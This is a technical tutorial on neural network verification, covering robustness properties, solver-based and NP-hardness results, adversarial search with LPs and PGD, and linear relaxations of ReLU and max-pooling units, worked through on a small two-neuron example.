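# Verifying neural networks by piecewise-linear relaxation and optimisation

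## The question a verifier answers, and a small network to work with

Verifying a trained neural network means proving that it behaves as required on every input in some region. Testing cannot do this, because even a million test inputs leave the points between them unchecked. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces the first attempts to the early 2000s, mostly for avionics. Interest revived when researchers found in 2014 that tiny changes to a correctly classified input can make a network misclassify it.

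### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, the bias. For the whole layer this is an affine map, z = W·a + b. An activation function then acts on each entry of z separately. The commonest one, and the main one here, is the ReLU, max(0, z), which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The number z that enters it is the neuron's pre-activation; the neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" when z is negative. The last layer usually has no activation function, so a network with one hidden layer computes

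f(x) = W2·max(0, W1·x + b1) + b2.

Verification starts after training has set the weights and biases, and treats them as constants. Many other layers fit the same scheme. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that convolutions and average pooling are affine, as is batch normalisation once training is over. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, is piecewise linear, like the ReLU.

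A verification question consists of a network f, a region X of inputs and a property of the output. In the basic case, linear inequalities describe both the region and the property, and the question is whether c·f(x) + d > 0 for every x in X.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver of the same name and applied it to such questions about 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five advisories, where the lowest score is best. One required property is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is in certain positions directly ahead. A violation would be an input in that region whose "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the other four.

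Solvers search for a violation of the property being checked. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) defines the problem as finding input and output values that satisfy a set of linear constraints and agree with the network, or concluding that there are none. VNN-LIB, the common file format, lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gave it a formal grammar and semantics. The field's annual competition still treats such a file as the description of a counterexample, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The terms can therefore mislead newcomers, because "unsatisfiable", or UNSAT, is the desired result. It means that no counterexample exists, while SAT means that the solver has found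 one.

A verifier can refute a property with a single input that violates it, which anyone can check by running the network. To prove the property, the verifier must show that an inequality holds over a continuum of inputs.

### Local robustness

The property that researchers check most often is local robustness: small changes to a given input should not change the network's classification. Take an input x0, say an image with one number per pixel, whose true class is t. Allow every coordinate to move by at most ε. The permitted inputs satisfy

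x0,i − ε ≤ xi ≤ x0,i + ε for every coordinate i,

which is a box, and two linear inequalities per coordinate describe it. It contains all the points within distance ε of x0 when distance means the largest change in any one coordinate. For images one usually intersects it with the range of valid pixel values, such as 0 to 1.

The network picks the class with the highest score. It classifies x as t, with no tie, exactly when

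ft(x) − fj(x) > 0 for every other class j.

Each of these differences is a linear function of the outputs, so checking that it stays positive is a verification question of the basic kind. We can build the subtraction into the last layer by subtracting row j of its weights and biases from row t, which leaves a network with a single output that must stay positive. A ten-class digit classifier has nine such properties to check per image, and it is robust at that image for that ε if and only if all nine hold.

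Katz and colleagues ran this test on one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points, using five values of ε at each. At the first point, the solver found counterexamples for ε = 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 and proved robustness for 0.025 and 0.01. The fifth point was robust for all five values of ε, but the proof took much longer for larger boxes, rising from 6 seconds at 0.01 to 14,560 seconds at 0.1. Repeating the test in a binary search over ε approximates the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the distance from x0 to the nearest input that the network classifies differently.

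### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to solve by hand shows most of what can go wrong. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2, a1 = max(0, z1)

z2 = x1 − x2, a2 = max(0, z2)

y = 2.5 − a1 − a2

The property to prove is that y is above 0 everywhere in the square. This can be read as a local robustness question. Suppose the true class always scores 2.5 and its only rival scores a1 + a2. Then y is the true class's margin over its rival, and the square is the box of radius 1 around the origin.

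The property is true. For any two numbers p and q, max(0, p) + max(0, q) equals the largest of 0, p, q and p + q, since each term contributes either its number or nothing, whichever is larger. With p = x1 + x2 and q = x1 − x2, the sum p + q is 2·x1. So a1 + a2 is the largest of

0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1,

and none of these can exceed 2 inside the square. Hence y is never below 0.5. It reaches 0.5 all along the edge x1 = 1, where a1 + a2 = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2 whatever x2 is.

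### The solvers

The argument above relied on a convenient identity. Real networks offer none, and verifiers hand the work to general-purpose solvers.

A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Some algorithms solve every LP in polynomial time, but Ehlers notes that the simplex method is often faster in practice, even though its worst case is exponential. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can encode whether a neuron is off or on. Such variables let MILPs represent ReLU networks, but they also make MILPs much harder to solve than LPs in general.

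A SAT solver takes a logical formula over true/false variables and looks for an assignment that makes it true. It guesses a value for one variable and works out what that forces on the others. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the reason as a new clause and backtracks. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines this kind of search with a second procedure that handles, for example, linear arithmetic. Leofante and colleagues give the example "x ≥ y, and (y > 0 or x > 0), and y ≤ 0". The SAT part works only on the skeleton "A, and (B or C), and not B" and returns A true, B false, C true. The arithmetic part then checks whether x ≥ y, y ≤ 0 and x > 0 can hold together. They can, for instance at x = 1, y = 0, so the formula is satisfiable. An SMT formula can represent a ReLU as "either z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0".

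### Why the exact question is hard

Without activation functions there would be little to do. The layers would collapse into one affine map, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) recalls that the standard verification questions then become linear programs. The same happens in a ReLU network once every neuron's state is known, because each ReLU then reduces to a = z or a = 0. In the small network there are four on/off patterns, and each gives one LP:

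| Neurons on | Where in the square | y | Smallest y there |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | x1 ≤ −\|x2\| | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| first only | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| second only | x2 ≤ −\|x1\| | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5 |
| both | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |

Solving four LPs gives an exact answer here, but the number of LPs can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Let l and u be proved lower and upper bounds on a neuron's pre-activation over the region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on throughout the region, and if u ≤ 0, it is off throughout. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs two cases, so n unstable neurons allow up to 2^n patterns. One ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which would allow up to 2^300 patterns, a 91-digit number, if all of them were unstable.

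Katz and colleagues argued that this is more than a weakness of one method: deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. That places it among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers one can check quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a verification question. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses by "and"; each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or"; the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true. A negation becomes 1 − x. A clause whose three parts have the values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

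1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 0 when all three are 0 and exactly 1 when at least one of them is 1. The output adds up the clauses. With m clauses, the output can reach m exactly when the formula is satisfiable, provided that every input is 0 or 1.

That proviso caused trouble, since a box also contains all the fractions in between. Katz and colleagues added for each input a gadget, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), and required its value to lie between 0 and ε, which was supposed to force x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it forces nothing: at x = 2ε, for a small ε, the gadget gives 0 and the input passes. The consequence is drastic. Set every input to one half, and every clause has the value 1, so the construction as published would declare every formula satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange's replacement is

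max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also mended the other half of the proof. To show that "yes" answers are quick to check, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing the counterexample itself, without showing that some counterexample has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange guess each neuron's on/off state and solve the resulting LP. The theorem stands, and the repair adds something useful: if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem takes only polynomial time. The piecewise-linear neurons are where the difficulty sits.

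Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The hardness also doesn't depend on finely tuned weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that even with a little random noise on every weight and bias, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently.

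Having few inputs helps because many on/off patterns then never occur. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, far fewer than 2^100. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) put the growth in the number of pieces at n^(h·d), for h hidden layers of at most n neurons and d inputs (hundreds or thousands for an image). They also proved that going through the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time.

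These are all worst-case results, and trained networks are often easier to verify. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after case splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

### Relaxation, restriction and three possible answers

The way around the exponential is to solve an easier problem whose answer still says something about the original. There are two ways to alter it. A relaxation replaces the network's real behaviours by a larger, simpler set that contains them all. Ehlers, for instance, encloses the bent graph of each ReLU in a triangle, which linear inequalities can describe. A restriction keeps only a smaller, simpler part of the real behaviours. Minimising y over each gives

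minimum over the relaxation ≤ true minimum ≤ minimum over the restriction.

If the left-hand number is above 0, the property holds. If the right-hand number is 0 or less, the property fails, and the point that attains it is a real counterexample. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because a violation in the relaxation may be one that the network never produces, and a restriction without violations leaves the rest of the region unexamined. Katz and colleagues describe one such restriction for neurons whose pre-activation can fall only slightly below 0. It excludes the negative values and treats the neuron as always on, so any counterexample found under it is also a counterexample for the original network.

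A verifier can therefore return one of three results: proved, refuted or undecided. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property it accepts. A verifier that solves one relaxation and stops can be sound but is not complete, because the relaxation is too loose to prove some true properties. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that raising the limit lets it settle more properties.

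Undecided cases are not rare on hard problems. For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, which went on to win, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained to be robust. With 1,000 seconds for each question, it left 2,994 undecided. Because a wrong answer is much worse than none, the competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for an undecided result and −150 for an incorrect one. A verifier can have bugs even if its method is sound, so one benchmark consists of 3-SAT formulas with known answers, encoded as ReLU networks much as in the hardness proof.

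### Interval arithmetic on the small network

The simplest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network, one layer at a time. The lower bound of a weighted sum is computed from the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight; the upper bound uses the opposite choices. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

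On the small network it goes as follows:

- x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], so z1 and z2 each lie in [−2, 2], and both neurons are unstable.
- a1 and a2 each lie in [0, 2].
- y is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

The bounds on z1, z2, a1 and a2 are all tight. Tjeng and colleagues note that interval arithmetic is always optimal for the first layer, because the inputs vary independently. The bounds become loose only in the last step. For a1 to equal 2, both inputs must be 1, and for a2 to equal 2, x1 must be 1 and x2 must be −1, so a1 and a2 cannot both equal 2. Interval arithmetic still allows for this combination, because it keeps the range of each neuron but ignores that the neurons share inputs.

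This loss can occur without an unstable neuron. In the smaller region where x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.25 and 0.25, both neurons are always on, so y is 2.5 − 2·x1 and a single LP would return the exact minimum of 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron above by 1.25 and proves only that y is at least 0.

On a box of radius r around the origin, the true minimum of y is 2.5 − 2r and the interval bound is 2.5 − 4r. The property holds for every r below 1.25, which is the minimum adversarial distortion of this classifier at the origin, but interval arithmetic can certify it only for r below 0.625, half that radius. At r = 1, the original question, the true minimum is 0.5 and the interval bound is −1.5, so the property is true but interval arithmetic can't prove it. The rest of the subject is about closing that gap with a practical amount of computation.

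## Looking for a counterexample first: linear programs inside one linear region

Even the tightest relaxation cannot prove a false property, so it makes sense to look for a violation before devoting much computation to a proof. A search often finds one. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 questions, and Ladner and colleagues report that 1,182 of the answers were counterexamples.

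A failed search leaves the question open, and how much the failure means depends on how the search works.

### Keeping every neuron in its present state

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, turned the search into a linear program. They wanted to know the minimum adversarial distortion at a given input. They began with an exact description of the network that has one variable for every value computed in it. An affine layer becomes a set of linear equations. Each ReLU becomes an either-or condition, much as in an SMT formula:

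(z < 0 and a = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and a = z).

Inequalities on the last layer require class j to score at least as high as every other class. Ties aside, the network labels x as j exactly when these constraints can all be satisfied together.

Only the word "or" keeps this from being an LP. Each alternative describes a convex set, but the two together form the bent graph of the ReLU, which is not convex. Bastani and colleagues removed every "or" by running the network on the input of interest, the seed x0, and keeping whichever alternative holds there. If a neuron is off at the seed, they require z ≤ 0 and a = 0; if it is on, they require z ≥ 0 and a = z. (The rule displayed in the fourth section of their paper swaps the two values of a by mistake; the encoding in the third section is correct.)

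Fixing all the states makes the network affine, as in the four cases of the small network. Each neuron then confines x to one side of a flat boundary, and together these conditions leave a convex region around the seed. The nearest point in that region with label j is the solution of an LP:

minimise t, subject to

−t ≤ xi − x0,i ≤ t for every coordinate i,

x lies in the region,

fj(x) ≥ fk(x) for every other class k.

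The smallest t is the distance, and the x that attains it is a counterexample. One could solve this linear program for every wrong class and take the minimum, but to save time, Bastani and colleagues solved it only for the class with the second-highest score at the seed.

The LP has an inequality for every ReLU, but usually only a few matter. In the paper's toy example, with eight hidden neurons, only two of the eight boundaries touch the region. The method therefore starts with the equations alone, solves that smaller LP, adds the inequalities that its solution violates, and solves again. Leaving out constraints cannot raise the minimum, so a solution that satisfies all of them is also optimal for the full LP. On a digit classifier this took about 1.5 seconds per input, against more than two minutes for the full LP.

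### A restriction, and how it can fail

Bastani and colleagues call their method a convex restriction and describe it as, in some sense, the opposite of a convex relaxation. As with any restriction, a counterexample found this way is genuine. However, the nearest counterexample may lie outside the region or belong to a class that nobody tried, so the method can overestimate the minimum adversarial distortion but never underestimate it.

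The small network from the previous section shows how badly this can go. Change the constant in its output from 2.5 to 1.5, so that the property is

y = 1.5 − a1 − a2 > 0,

and take (−0.1, 0) as the seed. Both pre-activations are −0.1 there, so both neurons are off. The region is the set of points where both stay off, and y equals 1.5 throughout it. The LP asks for a point in this region with y ≤ 0 and has no solution at any distance. Yet at (0.7, 0.8) the first neuron outputs 1.5 and the second outputs 0, so y = 0 and the property fails. That point is at distance 0.8 from the seed, and no counterexample is nearer.

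A slightly different seed, (0.1, 0), gives the opposite result. Both neurons are on there, so y is 1.5 − 2·x1 in the region, and the LP returns (0.75, 0) at distance 0.65, which is the exact minimum.

Bastani and colleagues had reason to expect the second kind of outcome more often, because earlier work had attributed adversarial examples to the locally linear behaviour of networks. Some linear regions are also large, as *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) illustrates with images. Still, the obvious remedy is to try more than one region. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, sampled random points near the seed and near the best counterexamples found so far, and solved the same kind of problem in each point's region. They measured Euclidean distance, which turns the LP into a quadratic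 program. On two small digit classifiers, they compared the results with exact minima from a MILP solver. Their attack found the exact minimum for all 50 test images on both networks. The L-BFGS attack, an older method that trades off distance against classification loss, returned distances up to 2.29 times the minimum. The Carlini-Wagner attack, then considered the best available, returned distances up to 1.45 times the minimum.

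### Frequency and severity

A distortion describes one input. To describe a whole network, Bastani and colleagues proposed two statistics, both for a chosen threshold ε:

- The adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose minimum adversarial distortion is at most ε.
- The adversarial severity is the average distortion among those inputs. A smaller number is worse, since it means that the counterexamples lie closer.

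They estimated both frequency and severity by using the LP's distances in place of the true ones. The LP's distances are never smaller than the true ones, so the estimated frequency is never too high. When two attacks give different frequencies, the higher one is therefore more accurate. The same rule doesn't apply to severity, because an attack that misses distant counterexamples can produce a lower average than a better attack.

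The main test used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST handwritten digits, with ε set to 20 of the 255 grey levels. The estimated frequency was 1.32% with the L-BFGS attack and 7.15% with the LP, which took about the same time to run. The estimated severities were similar, at 11.9 grey levels with L-BFGS and 12.4 with the LP.

The authors then tried to repair the network by fine-tuning, which here means adding the counterexamples to the training data and continuing to train. They did this separately with the counterexamples from each attack. After two rounds the results were:

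| Network | Test accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS counterexamples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on LP counterexamples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Fine-tuning on the counterexamples found by the L-BFGS attack reduced the network's measured vulnerability by a quarter when L-BFGS did the measuring, but by almost nothing when the LP did. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to the attack, learning to resist the particular points that L-BFGS finds while other counterexamples remained nearby. Researchers at the time often measured a defence with the same attack they had used to train it, and this result shows how misleading that can be.

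The same suspicion applies to the LP. Each fine-tuned network does best under the attack it was trained on, and 5.03% is only a lower bound on the true frequency. However, the LP version improved under both attacks, which counts in its favour.

The repair barely worked on a harder task. For a 23-layer network that classifies the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the LP found a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82 grey levels. Fine-tuning reduced the frequency only to 59.6% and raised the severity to 3.88, and test accuracy fell from 91.31% to 90.35%.

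### Projected gradient descent

Most searches today follow the gradient instead of solving LPs. The simplest version computes the gradient of the classification loss at the seed and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This single step takes little computation but often misses counterexamples. When Bastani and colleagues tried it on LeNet, it found one counterexample among the 10,000 test images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that the method underestimates how vulnerable a network is.

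Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack. Written for a margin y that the attacker wants to push to 0 or below, one step is

x ← P(x − α·sign(∇y(x))),

where α is the step size and P moves any coordinate that has left the permitted box back to the nearest edge. PGD usually starts from a random point in the box and runs again from several others. It needs no constraints for individual neurons, and it can cross from one linear region into the next.

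The small network illustrates how much the starting point matters. The property is again y = 1.5 − a1 − a2 > 0, the box has radius 0.8 around (−0.1, 0), and the step size is 0.2.

- From the seed itself, PGD never moves. Both neurons are off, so the gradient is zero.
- From (0.2, 0.1), where both neurons are on, y depends only on x1. PGD moves right until it reaches the edge of the box at (0.7, 0.1) and stays there with y = 0.1.
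- From (0.1, 0.3), where only the first neuron is on, PGD increases both coordinates. It passes through (0.3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7) and arrives at (0.7, 0.8), where y = 0.

About half of the starting points in this box lead to a counterexample, so the chance that ten random starts all miss is about one in a thousand.

To examine the effect of restarts on real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses for a given image were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

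Such points exist, at least in networks built to contain them. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks elsewhere in the same box. They kept only the planted counterexamples that survived both PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. This left 206 counterexamples across 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, with boxes of radius 0.5 and 0.2, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, so a gradient search can easily step over them.

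### Attacks inside verifiers

Zhou and colleagues point out that verifiers often run an attack as a quick preliminary check. In the 2026 competition, NNV tested a fixed number of sample inputs and began a proof only if none violated the property. Agate ran an attack and a proof attempt in parallel. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline by Konstantin Kaulen, ran PGD and then computed bounds from a relaxation, without splitting cases.

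SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples with a plain attack, 85% as many as the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN. But it proved only 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. On these benchmarks, a sophisticated verifier's advantage over a simple one is mostly in proving true properties.

Another entry, SobolBox, reports "unsat" when its search fails to find a violation. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by optimisation, and checks whether the range of outputs it has seen contains a violation. The organisers counted 204 of its "unsat" verdicts as correct and marked only two of the tool's answers wrong, but the tool's description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers would detect a wrong "unsat" only if another tool produced a valid counterexample.

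### Bracketing the distortion

An attack and a relaxation give complementary information about the minimum adversarial distortion. A counterexample at distance r shows that the distortion is at most r. A proof for the box of radius r shows that it is at least r. So

largest radius proved ≤ minimum adversarial distortion ≤ distance of the nearest counterexample found.

For the small network and the seed (−0.1, 0), the true distortion is 0.8. On a box of radius r, interval arithmetic gives each pre-activation an upper bound of 2r − 0.1. Once r exceeds 0.05, this gives y a lower bound of 1.7 − 4r, which proves the property for every r below 0.425. An attack that found only the counterexample (0.75, 0) would give an upper bound of 0.85 on the distortion, so it would lie between 0.425 and 0.85. A better attack can lower the upper bound to 0.8, and a tighter relaxation can raise the lower bound.

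On real networks the true value is usually unknown, so a wide bracket could be due to a loose lower bound, a loose upper bound, or both. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, checked their lower bounds on networks small enough for Reluplex to find the exact distortion. The exact values were two to three times the lower bounds, but the bounds took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. They also proved that, when distance is the sum of all coordinate changes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true value for every network with n neurons, unless P = NP.

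Closing the bracket completely requires an exact solver, which can start from a counterexample found by an attack. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the Carlini-Wagner attack to find a first counterexample for each of the nine wrong labels of ten digit images. Reluplex then searched for the nearest counterexample in each case, but some searches ran out of time.

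## Enclosing ReLU and max-pooling in linear inequalities

A linear program (LP) can keep the equations that interval arithmetic drops, such as z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 in the small network. Only the activation functions cannot be written directly as linear constraints. Bastani and colleagues made them linear by fixing each neuron's state, which confines the search to one linear region. Ehlers instead replaced each activation function with linear inequalities that all its input-output pairs satisfy, so the LP covers the whole input region.

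### The triangle around a ReLU

Take a neuron a = max(0, z) whose pre-activation z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Its graph runs along the horizontal axis from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). Ehlers encloses it with three inequalities:

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two inequalities hold because the larger of 0 and z is at least as large as either. The right-hand side of the third is the straight line through the two ends of the graph, which equals 0 at z = l and u at z = u. The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line between l and u.

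Together the inequalities describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the convex hull of the graph. No smaller convex region can contain the graph, because all three corners lie on it and any convex region that contains the corners also contains the triangle. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, prove more generally that the closed convex hull of any bounded activation function's graph lies between the greatest convex function below it and the smallest concave function above it. For the ReLU, these are the ReLU itself and the line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

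Verifiers still use the same upper line. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) lists it among the standard bounds, although its formula mistakenly has u + l in the denominator.

The triangle is unnecessary for stable neurons, because either a = z or a = 0 describes them exactly. A verifier has to treat stable neurons separately because the third inequality is false for a neuron with l > 0. At z = l, the inequality would require a ≤ 0, but the neuron outputs l.

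The share of stable neurons varies widely. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) trained the same small digit classifier in two ways and bounded its neurons over boxes of radius 0.1. On average, 27.8% of the ReLUs were provably stable after ordinary training, compared with 73.1% after training with a penalty on the size of the weights.

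For an unstable neuron, the vertical distance between the ReLU and the line measures how far the relaxation can overstate the output. To the left of 0 this distance is u·(z − l)/(u − l), which grows with z. To the right it is |l|·(u − z)/(u + |l|), which shrinks. The maximum is therefore at z = 0:

largest error = u·|l|/(u + |l|)

The triangle has a horizontal side of length |l| and a height of u, so its area is u·|l|/2. Some examples:

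| l | u | Largest error | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 2 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Halving both bounds halves the error and quarters the area. The error is also small if either bound is close to 0, since it is always less than the smaller of u and |l|. The relaxation therefore loses little accuracy on a neuron that is almost always on, even if its upper bound is large.

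### The triangle on the small network

Both pre-activations of the small network lie between −2 and 2, so the upper lines are

a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1.

Adding them gives

a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3,

and hence y = 2.5 − a1 − a2 ≥ −0.5. Interval arithmetic gave −1.5 and the true minimum is 0.5, so the triangles remove half of the error. The property remains unproved.

An LP solver returns the same bound and a point that attains it, for example x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with a1 = a2 = 1.5. Both pre-activations are 1 at this input, and 1.5 lies on the upper line. Running the network once on the same input gives a1 = a2 = 1 and y = 0.5, which shows that the violation exists only in the relaxation.

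On a box of radius r around the origin, the same calculation gives y ≥ 2.5 − 3r, which certifies every radius below 0.833. Interval arithmetic certifies radii below 0.625, and the true distortion is 1.25.

The triangles lose accuracy only on their upper side, because their two lower edges coincide with the ReLU. If the output were 2.5 + a1 + a2, minimising it would push a1 and a2 down onto those lower edges, and the LP would return the exact minimum. The LP would also do so for any network with one hidden layer and only positive output weights. In the small network both weights are −1, so minimising the output pushes a1 and a2 up to the upper edges.

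### Max-pooling

Max-pooling units, d = max(c1, ..., ck), are common in image classifiers, but Reluplex did not support them. Ehlers proposed the constraints

d ≥ ci for every i,

d ≤ lmax + (c1 − l1) + ... + (ck − lk),

where li is a lower bound on ci and lmax is the largest of these lower bounds. The upper constraint is valid because every bracket is at least 0. If cj is the largest input, the right-hand side is at least lmax + cj − lj, which is at least cj.

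Ehlers points out that the constraints use no upper bounds on the inputs and states that they are the tightest linear constraints possible. A case with two inputs between 0 and 1 contradicts this. The upper constraint becomes d ≤ c1 + c2, so at c1 = c2 = 1 it allows an output of 2, although the true output never exceeds 1. Even interval arithmetic gives d ≤ 1. Salman and colleagues also remark that these constraints are not optimal. (Their restatement of the upper constraint has the wrong signs.)

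The statement is correct if one knows only the lower bounds. Suppose that both inputs are at least 0 and have no upper bound. The output is 2 at (2, 0) and at (0, 2), so every convex region that contains the graph also contains an output of 2 at their midpoint, (1, 1). An upper bound of 1 on each input excludes the two outer points, and the constraint can then be tighter.

With both inputs between 0 and 1, the tightest upper constraint follows from the corners of the square. The maximum is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three corners, and the smallest concave function with at least these values is the smaller of c1 + c2 and 1. The convex hull is therefore

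d ≥ c1, d ≥ c2, d ≤ c1 + c2, d ≤ 1.

Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended this to more inputs and unequal bounds. Their constraints all fit one pattern, in which λ can be any number not below lmax:

d ≤ λ + the sum over i of max(0, ui − λ)·(ci − li)/(ui − li).

To see why this is valid, let cj again be the largest input. If uj ≤ λ, the right-hand side is at least λ, which is at least cj. If uj > λ, then λ plus the j-th term is the height, at cj, of the straight line from (lj, λ) to (uj, uj). This height is at least cj because λ ≥ lj. The other terms are not negative, so the right-hand side is also at least cj.

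Ostrovsky and colleagues use three values of λ: lmax, the smallest upper bound that is not below lmax, and the second-largest upper bound. If the second-largest upper bound is below lmax, one input is always the largest and d equals it. The constraint for λ = lmax already improves on Ehlers's, because it multiplies each bracket by a factor of at most 1. In a toy network with two max-pooling units, the new constraints lowered the LP's upper bound on the output from 7 to 6.5.

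For two or three inputs, these constraints and d ≥ ci describe the convex hull exactly. For four inputs, as in the common 2×2 pooling, one face can be missing. Using every upper bound above lmax as a value of λ completes the hull, which can be checked by eliminating the auxiliary variables from a formulation by Anderson and colleagues. Their result also covers the harder case in which the values being compared are weighted sums of the same inputs. The number of inequalities is then exponential in the number of inputs, but an algorithm can quickly find the one that a given point violates most.

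Some fast verifiers can use only one upper constraint per unit. In *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) chose the one in which λ is the second-largest upper bound. This constraint is never looser than the one used by an earlier verifier, DeepPoly, which bounds d above by a constant, the largest ui. With the new constraint, they could certify radii up to 62% larger than DeepPoly's.

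A tool that supports only ReLUs can rewrite the maximum. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses the identity

max(c1, c2) = max(0, c1 − c2) + max(0, c2 − l2) + l2

and handles four inputs as a knockout tournament of pairs. The identity is exact, but relaxing it loses accuracy. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the difference c1 − c2 lies between −1 and 1. The triangle then gives d ≤ (c1 + c2 + 1)/2, which allows 1.5 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (0, 0), where the true outputs are 1 and 0.

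### Computing the bounds on each neuron

The triangles require bounds l and u for every neuron before the LP can be built. Interval arithmetic supplies the first bounds, but they become looser in deeper layers. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) note in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that interval bounds typically grow exponentially with depth.

The LP can tighten the bounds l and u on a neuron's pre-activation. With all earlier neurons enclosed in triangles, minimising the pre-activation instead of the network's output gives a valid lower bound, and maximising it gives an upper bound. With the new bounds, the neuron gets a smaller triangle, or none if it turns out to be stable, which helps tighten the bounds on neurons in later layers.

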